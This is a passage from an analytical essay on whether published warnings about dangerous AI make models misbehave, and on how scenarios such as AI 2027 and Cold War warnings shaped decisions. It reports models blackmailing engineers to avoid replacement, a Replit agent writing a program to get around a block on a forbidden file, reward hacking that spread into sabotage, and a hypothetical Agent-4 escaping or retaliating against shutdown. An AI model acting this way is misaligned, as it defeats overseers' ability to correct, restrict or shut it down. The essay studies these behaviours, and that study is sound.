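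Timing therefore seems to matter at least as much as quantity. Real warnings are scattered throughout pretraining, which resembles the condition with the good outcome. If developers repeated them in the higher-quality text they often save for the end of training, this would resemble the harmful condition.

Stories of AI behaving well had the largest effect. Before post-training, the model that trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 36 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. After post-training, the difference was about 25 points, so around two-thirds of the benefit remained, compared with less than half of the benefit from filtering.

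These models were too weak to carry out the schemes in the questions, so the experiment measured only which action they picked from a list. Training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each condition and see how much the results varied by chance. Their post-training left out several methods that leading companies use, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people.

### A near-replication at OpenAI

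In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same kind of documents on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on 230,000 about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematical reasoning and coding, without safety training that might have obscured the documents' effect.

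On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the copy trained on good AIs did best and the copy trained on bad AIs did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in that study and largely disappeared in more realistic tests. In most of the conversation tests, the copy trained on bad AIs behaved about as well as the copy trained on good ones, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. When the models carried out tasks as agents instead of just answering, they did not differ significantly on average.

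OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly, may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn good behaviour later. This resembles the explanation for why stories of AIs behaving badly seemed to help in the earlier experiment, but neither team has shown that it is right. The models may also have behaved better only because they recognised the tests.

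The result weakens but does not refute the case that warnings make advanced models dangerous. OpenAI's researchers used about 340 million tokens of documents, far less than the more than 5 billion that the earlier team added throughout training. They also added the documents after ordinary pretraining, so they could not test the effect of exposure throughout training. But the earlier experiment found that, before post-training, late additions had the largest effect, so OpenAI's timing should have made an effect easier to find, at least at that stage.

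### Blackmail and science fiction

In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when it learned it might be replaced. Anthropic later found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme test, most models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death, though Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived".

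A year later, Anthropic said it believed that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil" (Euronews, 2026). Some reports treated this as proven. Silicon Canals (2026) corrected its article in October, explaining that it had presented science fiction as a proven cause when it was only the researchers' preferred hypothesis.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the evidence behind the statement. The researchers had considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether some other part of training had encouraged it, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now favour the last explanation. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. They think that when the model met a dramatic situation in which it could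 do so, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. They consider science fiction the most likely source of those expectations.

Two findings support this account. In a test where Claude could sabotage medical research, it behaved much worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name, which suggests that its good behaviour depends partly on the Claude character. Models also misbehaved less after the researchers trained them on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through further training with rewards.

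The success of good stories doesn't show that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues report no experiment in which they removed science fiction from pretraining. They also cut misbehaviour in a set of tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent without changing pretraining, by training on conversations in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. So even if the stories supplied the idea of blackmail, better post-training could largely suppress it.

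It is also unclear which stories help. Tice and colleagues added fiction about kind AIs to the training data, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this helped far less than short documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They suggest that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, or that their small models could not apply the lessons of gentle stories to harder cases. Anthropic's models were larger, and many of its stories explained the AI's reasons for behaving well.

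Models still misbehaved after the blackmail problem ended. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Whether the behaviour would arise anyway

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered the charge in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. It argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though the internet is full of stories about murderous robots. The group also expects developers to rely increasingly on rewarding success at difficult tasks, which it thinks will produce models that seek power because power helps them succeed.

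Their example is an AI agent at the software company Replit. To solve a problem, it edited a file it had been ordered to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a separate program to get around the block and then tried to persuade human users to make the change. Stories about evil machines aren't needed to explain this, because editing the file was the easiest way to finish the job. A science fiction writer who replied to the Transformer article likewise argued that an AI in a novel resists being switched off because resisting serves its goals, and that a real one would have the same reason.

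A later experiment at Anthropic shows that incentives can produce serious misbehaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. The documents alone did not make it misaligned, but after it learned to cheat during training, it also behaved badly in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment. As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was allowed. If permission to cheat changes what a model learns from cheating, incentives are not the whole explanation, and what the model has learned from human writing about cheats may matter too.

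The *AI 2027* group's reply is weakest for situations that post-training doesn't cover. One reader objected at the time that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on characters it learned in pretraining. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion about blackmail. Post-training may well have more influence overall but still fail in the rare situations that matter most.

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI stories cause models to misbehave or only make them misbehave sooner. If the stories are the cause, a model that had never seen them would stay safe however long developers rewarded it for success. If they only speed up the misbehavior, that model would eventually misbehave too, but later in its training or only once it was more capable. Either effect could raise the risk, but only the first would come close to a self-fulfilling prophecy.

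Filtering these stories out of the training data would solve the problem if the stories caused it, but would only delay it if they made it appear sooner. A delay might give researchers time to find a better remedy, but it might also hide the problem while models are weak enough to study safely, so that it first appears in a more dangerous model.

The best evidence does not settle the question. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* still chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, so text about AI cannot explain all such choices. But the filter was imperfect, the remaining text still described many scheming people, and a model choosing at random would have chosen that action 50 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's experiment, the differences between the copies mostly faded with further training, but their behaviour also improved on nearly all the conversation tests. That training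 produced no sign of the power-seeking that the *AI 2027* group expects.

A better test would compare capable models trained with and without stories about AI, rewarding both for success on long, difficult tasks. If both eventually misbehaved but the model trained on the stories did so first, the stories would have made the misbehavior start earlier. If only that model misbehaved, the stories would have caused it.

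### Old fiction and new warnings

Even if stories of dangerous AI influence models, a new warning may add very little. AI Futures Project calls its own writing "a drop in the ocean" because models already learn from thousands of stories about bad AIs, thousands about good ones and millions about people. In the experiment that added stories of bad AIs throughout training, a 50,000-token scenario would be about one part in 100,000 of those stories. Together they had only a modest effect, which post-training reversed.

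A scenario may have more influence than its length suggests if it is very specific, or if it is famous enough that other people summarise it, argue about it and write sequels. The *AI 2027* group admits that if its scenario proved eerily accurate, a future AI might recognise itself in it. The group also reports one expert's view that studies of a particular named model are a greater concern than writing about AI in general, because a later version might identify with that model. Claude 4's imitation of published transcripts fits this view. Old science fiction may therefore matter because there is so much of it, and recent safety research because it describes real models. To compare their effects, researchers would have to remove one from the training data and leave the other in.

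### Filtering, adding or keeping quiet

Companies can change what their models learn without asking anyone to stop writing about dangerous AI. They can remove stories of dangerous AI from the training data, though Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90 per cent of the problematic text. They can also label the stories as bad examples, which might help a model recognise similar unlabelled ones. Or they can add stories about AIs that behave well. One organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an AI fiction publishing house for this purpose.

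In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good stories about AI to the training data reduced misaligned choices far more than filtering the data did, but it also lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four points on average. Tice and colleagues point out that many of their good stories show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas a model trained on filtered data may never have learned why the action is harmful.

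Some people would go further and keep certain warnings private. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after Anthropic's experiment with documents about cheating, advised against publicly discussing AI threats that are especially novel, hard to guess or catastrophic, but supported open discussion of everything else. The case for silence is strongest when an idea appears nowhere else and developers could not easily filter it out, and weak for familiar stories about AI takeovers, which have been in print for decades.

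Withholding research also prevents other people from checking and using it. OpenAI could run its near-replication because the earlier team had published its documents and questions, and it borrowed the blackmail test from Anthropic's work. But as Silicon Canals notes, publication means that newer models' pretraining data may include descriptions of the blackmail test, so a model that passes may have learned only how to behave in that test.

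## Scenario exercises and the search for points of intervention

Frightening messages work better when they come with a remedy that people believe in, but someone has to find that remedy first. The strongest case for catastrophe scenarios is that they help people find it. An official who reads that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone does not learn what to change. A writer who describes the catastrophe month by month has to decide what each person knew and did, so readers can look for moments when someone might have acted differently.

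Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research institute RAND, used invented stories in this way to think about nuclear war. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision-points". Pierre Wack developed the method at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), he recalled that his first scenarios did little good because they only listed uncertainties managers already knew about. He then asked what the oil-producing countries would want to do, and concluded that they would limit production and the price would jump. He also showed managers that the untroubled future they were planning for would require three miracles at once.

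The oil price did jump in 1973. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, credit scenario planning with helping Shell cope much better than its competitors, and the story made the method popular in business. But this is one company's success, and people rarely write about firms that used scenario planning and gained nothing.

Writing a scenario can also expose a weak policy. Suppose a government plans to stop any company whose model fails a safety test. A writer who wants to show this rule preventing a disaster must decide who runs the test, what happens if the model recognises the test, and whether the company in second place stops too. If she can't write a believable story in which the rule works, the rule probably needs changing.

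### Where a small push goes a long way

The idea of a leverage point comes from the study of systems. In *Leverage Points* (1999), the American systems scientist Donella Meadows ranked twelve kinds of places to intervene in a system. She put numbers such as taxes and subsidies at the bottom, although politicians spend most of their time on them. She ranked changing who receives information higher, and then, in ascending order, changing the rules, the system's goals and the beliefs behind them. In one of her examples, a group of Dutch houses were alike except for the location of the electricity meter, which was in the basement in some and the front hall in others. Families who passed the meter every day used about 30 per cent less electricity, at the same price.

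Meadows also passed on a warning from her teacher Jay Forrester that people often find the right place to intervene in a system and then push it in the wrong direction. In AI, the leading developer's lead may be such a place. A longer lead gives that developer time for safety work, but a government that tries to lengthen it may frighten its rival into hurrying.

### The committee's decision in AI 2027

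The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in the autumn of 2027, after a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4's misalignment. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and political figures must decide whether to keep using the model. Its members have worrying but inconclusive evidence about Agent-4, and they know China is close behind. In the Race ending, they keep using it after some quick fixes that seem to work. In the Slowdown ending, they lock the shared memory through which its copies communicate, and research slows while they investigate.

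The committee has the same evidence in both endings but acts on it differently. Unlike the committee, readers already know from the story that Agent-4 is disloyal. A real committee would also have to decide without being told whether its AI was loyal.

The vote also depends on what came before it, which readers may miss if they look only at the vote. Someone inside the company had to speak up, researchers had to notice the warning signs, the committee needed the power to stop the work, and the company needed enough of a lead to feel able to delay. People could work on all of these now, for instance by protecting whistleblowers or giving outside inspectors access to models. Most of this work would change information or rules, which Meadows ranked well above adjusting numbers.

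The vote is also not enough by itself. Agent-4 has to submit to being shut down, the researchers have to succeed in building a safer model, and the American government has to cope with China, which doesn't pause in either ending and finishes with a misaligned AI of its own. The writers also developed the two endings differently. They wrote Race first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added Slowdown to show how things might go better from much the same starting point.

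### What happens when people play the race

In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of governments and companies and make their decisions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on one called Intelligence Rising, which its facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. In the version they describe, two teams play states and two play technology companies. On each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", which shows how AI advances depend on one another. The facilitator then decides the outcome of all the moves together, based on each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

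According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, races destabilised the simulated world, and international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could dramatically change a game. Players repeatedly negotiated international agreements, which repeatedly came under strain. This supports the claim that players can find ways out of a race, but also suggests that agreements are easier to sign than to maintain.

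The paper's findings come from an elicitation expert's interviews with the game's three senior facilitators about what they had learned, not from a statistical comparison of 43 recorded outcomes. The findings therefore depend on what the facilitators remembered and thought important. The game also starts from conditions resembling a race, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the fact that players raced is weak evidence that real governments would. Players' attempts to escape the race are more informative, though the facilitator decided whether those attempts worked.

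*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises of its own, but its writers do not seem to have published a count of the outcomes. One player has described two of the group's games. In one, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily.

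The second game went badly because China had almost nothing to offer. The United States had more computing power and could expect to win the race if talks failed, provided it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. Two games can't establish much, but they suggest that the same policy may succeed or fail depending on who proposes it and how early.

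Most players in these exercises chose to take part. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, on the *AI 2027* website, has a form for anyone who wants to run the exercise or have the group run it. People who fill it in probably take AI takeover more seriously than the average minister does. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) sought out officials instead. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, they had groups of 15 to 20 senior policymakers play cabinet members facing a simulated AI crisis.

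Exercises can expose a lack of preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes Peter Huang, who took part in a simulation of AI-driven crises and said there was no plan or manual for any of the contingencies. He also thought it impossible to write one that covered them all. To find out whether such discoveries change what officials do, researchers would have to compare players' later decisions at work with those of similar officials who had not played. Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate paper evaluating the game's effect on its participants, which could provide some of this evidence.

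### How a story changes the odds in a reader's head

The detail that helps a reader find a decision point can also distort her estimate of the danger. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) reports that those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other group did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event more probable when it comes to mind easily.

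Struggling to picture an event can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented illness. Students who imagined familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. An abstract lecture on misalignment might therefore reassure some people who try and fail to picture it, while a story with drones and a named company would alarm them.

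A second error is to judge a scenario more likely because it has more detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment they ran with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high. But two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone, so the second estimate should not have been higher. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

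If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a 35 per cent chance of coming true. A reader who finds every step plausible may still finish almost certain that it will happen. A single forecast date can also hide wide uncertainty. According to a review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine*, co-author Eli Lifland's 80 per cent range for the time AI would need to acquire one of the required skills ran from two weeks to 18 months. His range for the time it would need to become cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.

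There is still a case for scenarios despite these errors. *AI 2027* could be wrong about most of its details and the same disaster could still happen by another route, and the chance of disaster is the sum over all routes. A reader who dismissed the danger may also have started with too low an estimate, in which case even an irrational increase would bring it closer to the truth. Carroll's experiment shows that imagining an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it is, but nobody knows what the right estimate is for AI.

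### Better plans and worse forecasts

Wack wrote several scenarios to guard against the appeal of a single story. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes five futures for European policymakers, including one in which AI's capabilities stop improving for a time. An official can then ask which policies would be useful in most of them. *AI 2027* has two endings, but both involve the same rapid progress and race, so it offers little help to anyone who doubts that either will happen.

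Some experiments support using several scenarios. *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) found that scenario planning made people's choices depend less on whether the options were worded as gains or losses. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) found that industry experts thought better of an investment after using a scenario in which it would pay off, and worse of it after one in which it wouldn't. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer investments that they could adapt later.

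Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, found that considering scenarios can distort experts' estimates of probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described asking experts to consider various ways the future might turn out and estimate the probability of each. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then often added up to more than 100 per cent. The problem was worst among the flexible thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, because they could convince themselves that almost any scenario was plausible.

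These findings conflict less than they seem to. Overestimating the chance of an event may not matter much when planners are working out how they would respond to it, but it matters a great deal when they use the estimate to decide how much to spend or whether to strike first. A government could reasonably use *AI 2027* to rehearse a response to a disobedient model but ignore it when estimating how soon China will build one.

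A newer experiment distinguishes feeling close to a danger from wanting to do something about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with an AI system that suggested what might come next. In the first study, of 1,007 Americans, the main group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, of 894 people, the main group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same general subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

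| Effect of writing one's own story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Risk felt closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk felt closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More policy support, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

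Both risks felt much closer to people who had written about them, but only the satellite story clearly changed their views on policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this is because science funding is more polarised. The science story also had smaller effects on people who already knew the issue well. As AI becomes more familiar and partisan, scenarios may still make the danger feel close but persuade fewer people to support any particular response.

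### Whether the happy ending is believable

A scenario in which disaster is avoidable has to make the escape believable too. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but giving only its author's views, praises AI 2027 but considers only its Race ending realistic. The reviewer finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the Slowdown ending and calls it "an exercise in hope". He does not object to such exercises if writers label them clearly.

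His most awkward objection is that Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*. It would know that a committee might shut it down, and would have escaped from its data centre or prepared retaliation beforehand. He also doubts that the American and Chinese leaders would take misalignment so seriously. They are used to managing people, so they would ask for better oversight when they needed a fundamentally different kind of machine. He expects any country that stopped alone to fall behind. If both stopped, enthusiasts would continue the work elsewhere. He therefore thinks that only a worldwide moratorium is likely to succeed, and that it would be extremely hard to arrange.

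AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has partly accepted the first objection. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, starts by assuming that Agent-4 might not "go down without a fight". If Agent-4 fought and won, the committee's vote would come too late to be a leverage point, and readers would have to look for one before anybody built Agent-4.

The reviewer also considers the charge that stories like this one help bring about what they describe. He agrees that people must not assume they have to race or can't make binding agreements. But he thinks forecasters should tell the truth, and Race seems truer to him than Slowdown. He hopes a public document will help create common knowledge of why racing is a bad strategy, so that people can abandon it together. This works only if readers remember the argument against racing better than the depiction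 of a rival who races.

An implausible happy ending can still be useful if readers treat it as Wack treated Shell's untroubled future, as a list of the miracles it would require. People can then work on making each one happen. The danger is that the ending will instead reassure readers that a sensible committee will intervene in time.

Writers have since tried to describe success at greater length. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for an international deal among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of in a single year. This removes one of Slowdown's weaknesses, since nobody has to stop alone, but it also requires two governments that distrust each other to agree on inspections before either feels sure of winning. In the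 tabletop game where a pause worked, the players had assumed that the American government wanted one.

### Whether a leverage point gives people confidence

Showing readers where to intervene should give them some of the sense of efficacy that frightening messages often fail to provide. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI scenario. The closest evidence is Roniger's finding that people who read about promising work on AI risk had more confidence in regulation, but the article they read did not ask them to imagine making a particular decision.

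Most readers of *AI 2027* could not influence its committee, and even people with power may not be able to make the decision alone. After AI agents from OpenAI's internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts thought no single company could credibly slow down. A company that did so would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The laboratories wanted the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

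For a company head, the useful place to intervene may be the meeting where competitors agree to ask for such rules. A scenario built around that meeting would give him something he could do, though it would be less exciting to read than one about a vote on the fate of the world.

A leverage point can also discourage people who don't control it. A Brazilian diplomat who reads about a decision in Washington, or watches the game in which China's proposals failed, might reasonably conclude that his own country doesn't matter. An American hawk might conclude from Slowdown that the United States needs a bigger lead over China.

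Researchers could test this by giving one group of officials only the Race ending, a second group both endings, and a third group both endings and a plan for verifying a slowdown. They would then ask each official privately whether slowing down would work and what he or she could do about it that month.

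## Warnings and outcomes in nuclear arms, epidemics and elections

Historians can sometimes trace what a government did after it received a warning, although no one can run an experiment that warns some governments and not others. In the nuclear age, warnings about a rival's progress tended to speed up weapons building, while warnings about a catastrophe that both sides would share sometimes supported restraint. If that pattern holds, the effect of a warning depends more on what people fear than on how much they fear it. But the pattern rests on a few cases whose outcomes had many causes, so each case needs a comparison that suggests what would have happened without the warning.

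### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. At first the letter produced only a committee and a little money. The full American programme, the Manhattan Project, began in 1942, after British physicists calculated that a bomb was feasible. Fear of Germany did not lead to a crash programme until officials also believed that a bomb would work.

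American officials thought Germany might have a two-year lead. According to the Nuclear Museum, they assumed, unless they learned otherwise, that the best German scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry. This was hard to correct because the American project's leaders could not tell military intelligence anything about atomic energy, so intelligence officers did not know what to look for.

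In the autumn of 1943, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, created a unit called Alsos to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, according to The New York Review of Books. Its teams followed the Allied armies across Europe and captured most of the key German scientists, along with uranium ore and thousands of documents (Nuclear Museum, *Alsos Mission*, 2014). Big Think reports that captured papers the physicist Samuel Goudsmit read in Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, because they had not worked out how to refine the uranium.

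After the war, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded them as they heard the news of Hiroshima. In Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*, Horst Korsching says that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany.

The warning about a German atomic bomb overestimated how close Germany was to building one. It did not fulfil itself, since Germany never built a bomb, but it helped bring about the first atomic weapons, which the United States used against Japan. Fear of a German bomb explains why the American programme started much better than it explains why the work continued after the mistake was corrected. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him, and the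 first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

Germany is the nearest comparison. Its physicists had little fear of an American bomb, and their programme stayed small, which fits the idea that fear of a rival speeds up building. But Germany also had less industry to spare, and Korsching blamed his colleagues' habit of dismissing one another's work. The Soviet Union complicates the case for keeping quiet, because in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

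### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. That December, American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority", according to an essay published by the CIA (1975). Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, began to warn of a "missile gap". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

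The American agencies disagreed about how large the missile gap would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum, sets out their 1960 forecasts of how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have ready to launch.

| Forecast made in 1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

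In September 1961, new information caused a "sharp downward revision" to 10 to 25 launchers, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the State Department. Later histories usually count just four missiles at the one operational base. Even the lowest forecast had been too high by at least a factor of two, and the highest came from the Air Force, which stood to operate most of the American missiles built in response. This raises the question of whether the gap was a reason for building missiles or an excuse, though it doesn't prove that the Air Force was dishonest.

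Much of the American build-up would probably have happened without the warning of a missile gap, though perhaps more slowly. The United States went on building after the revision showed that there was no gap, and it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. President Eisenhower had also approved large missile programmes, even though he had doubted the gap all along.

The Soviet buildup that followed looks more like a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1963, American analysts saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the number of American weapons, but they judged it "far from willing to accept a position of strategic inferiority", according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 by mid-1965. By about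 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

If the American build-up provoked the Soviet one, the false alarm helped to create a real missile gap about ten years later, much as Jervis's spiral model would predict. But the Soviet leaders had other reasons to build. They had backed down over Cuba in 1962, and they might have wanted equality with the United States even without the American build-up.

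### A film that frightened a president

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Its origins resemble those of an AI catastrophe scenario. According to an Arms Control Today article, also titled *The Day After*, the director and the writer had noticed "Charlottesville", a short fictional account of life after a nuclear war that a congressional agency had appended to a technical report. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62 per cent of the people watching television at the time.

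For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans just before and just after the film's broadcast. They found no shift in public opinion against the arms race, though many people had expected the film to cause one.

A survey taken within hours could miss slower effects. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. They asked people how much they thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. They argued that reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's effects. Among students, those who watched felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while those who didn't watch became somewhat more favourable towards nuclear war. But the students had chosen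 whether to watch, and most other studies of the film found nothing similar. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, concludes that the public thought nuclear war no more imminent after the film than before, and suggests that people may have reached saturation point.

The film may have had more effect on Ronald Reagan, who watched it at Camp David about a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to sharply reverse his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union.

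The rest of the diary entry makes the film's role in this less clear. Mental Floss quotes Reagan's conclusion that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". That was already his policy, and within days of the broadcast the first of a new generation of American missiles arrived in West Germany.

Reagan had other reasons to be afraid. History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified* describes papers from February 1982, prepared for his first full briefing on American war plans, that predicted up to 80 million American losses in a Soviet attack. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* discusses records showing that Soviet military leaders genuinely feared a Western first strike. We can't separate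 the film's effect on Reagan from the effects of these other events.

### Nuclear winter

The film's audience also heard about a new danger that autumn. American and Soviet scientists had calculated that smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, block the sun, cool the planet and ruin harvests, even in countries that no bomb had hit. If they were right, a country that launched a nuclear first strike would starve even if the enemy never fired back.

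Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) argue in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* that research on nuclear winter helped to end the arms race. Their best evidence is statements by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In a 1985 interview, Reagan recalled that a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". The number of nuclear weapons in the world has fallen to less than a sixth of what it was in the 1980s.

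Robock and some of his co-authors did the research whose influence they describe, so they are not neutral judges. Gorbachev was also speaking long after the event and had good reason to remember acting from moral conviction. But Smithsonian Magazine reports that as early as 1988, when he met Reagan, Gorbachev named Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had publicised the theory, as a major influence on ending proliferation. The effect on Reagan seems weaker. In The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016), the journalist Andrew Revkin says that Gorbachev embraced the theory while Reagan "talked about it a little bit". Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2022) show that American officials took the theory seriously enough to study it for years, and that Reagan called it "theoretically possible".

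Even in Gorbachev's case, nuclear winter is only one possible explanation. The Soviet Union was struggling to pay for the arms race, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 showed him how much damage a single reactor could cause.

Other countries offer a better comparison than the two leaders' memoirs. Robock and colleagues describe a 2007 calculation that a war between India and Pakistan using 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cool the world by more than 1°C and damage harvests far away. Both countries have enlarged their arsenals since then. In 2017, after hearing about such effects, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed countries has ratified it.

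Robock and colleagues go further and say that widespread awareness of nuclear winter has kept nuclear states from using their weapons. But no state used them between 1945 and 1983 either, before anyone had heard of nuclear winter.

Critics also dispute the science. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, argues that the one-dimensional model behind the 1983 warning overestimated the smoke and that better models predict much smaller effects. Some scientists began to call it "nuclear autumn" instead. Robock and colleagues reply that modern simulations of a full-scale war still produce freezing summers, and that the cold would last longer than anyone thought in 1983. Revkin thinks the theory had already served its purpose by the time scientists revised it. If so, a warning can be useful even if it is partly wrong, although the people who issue it may not be believed next time.

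### Cases that break the pattern

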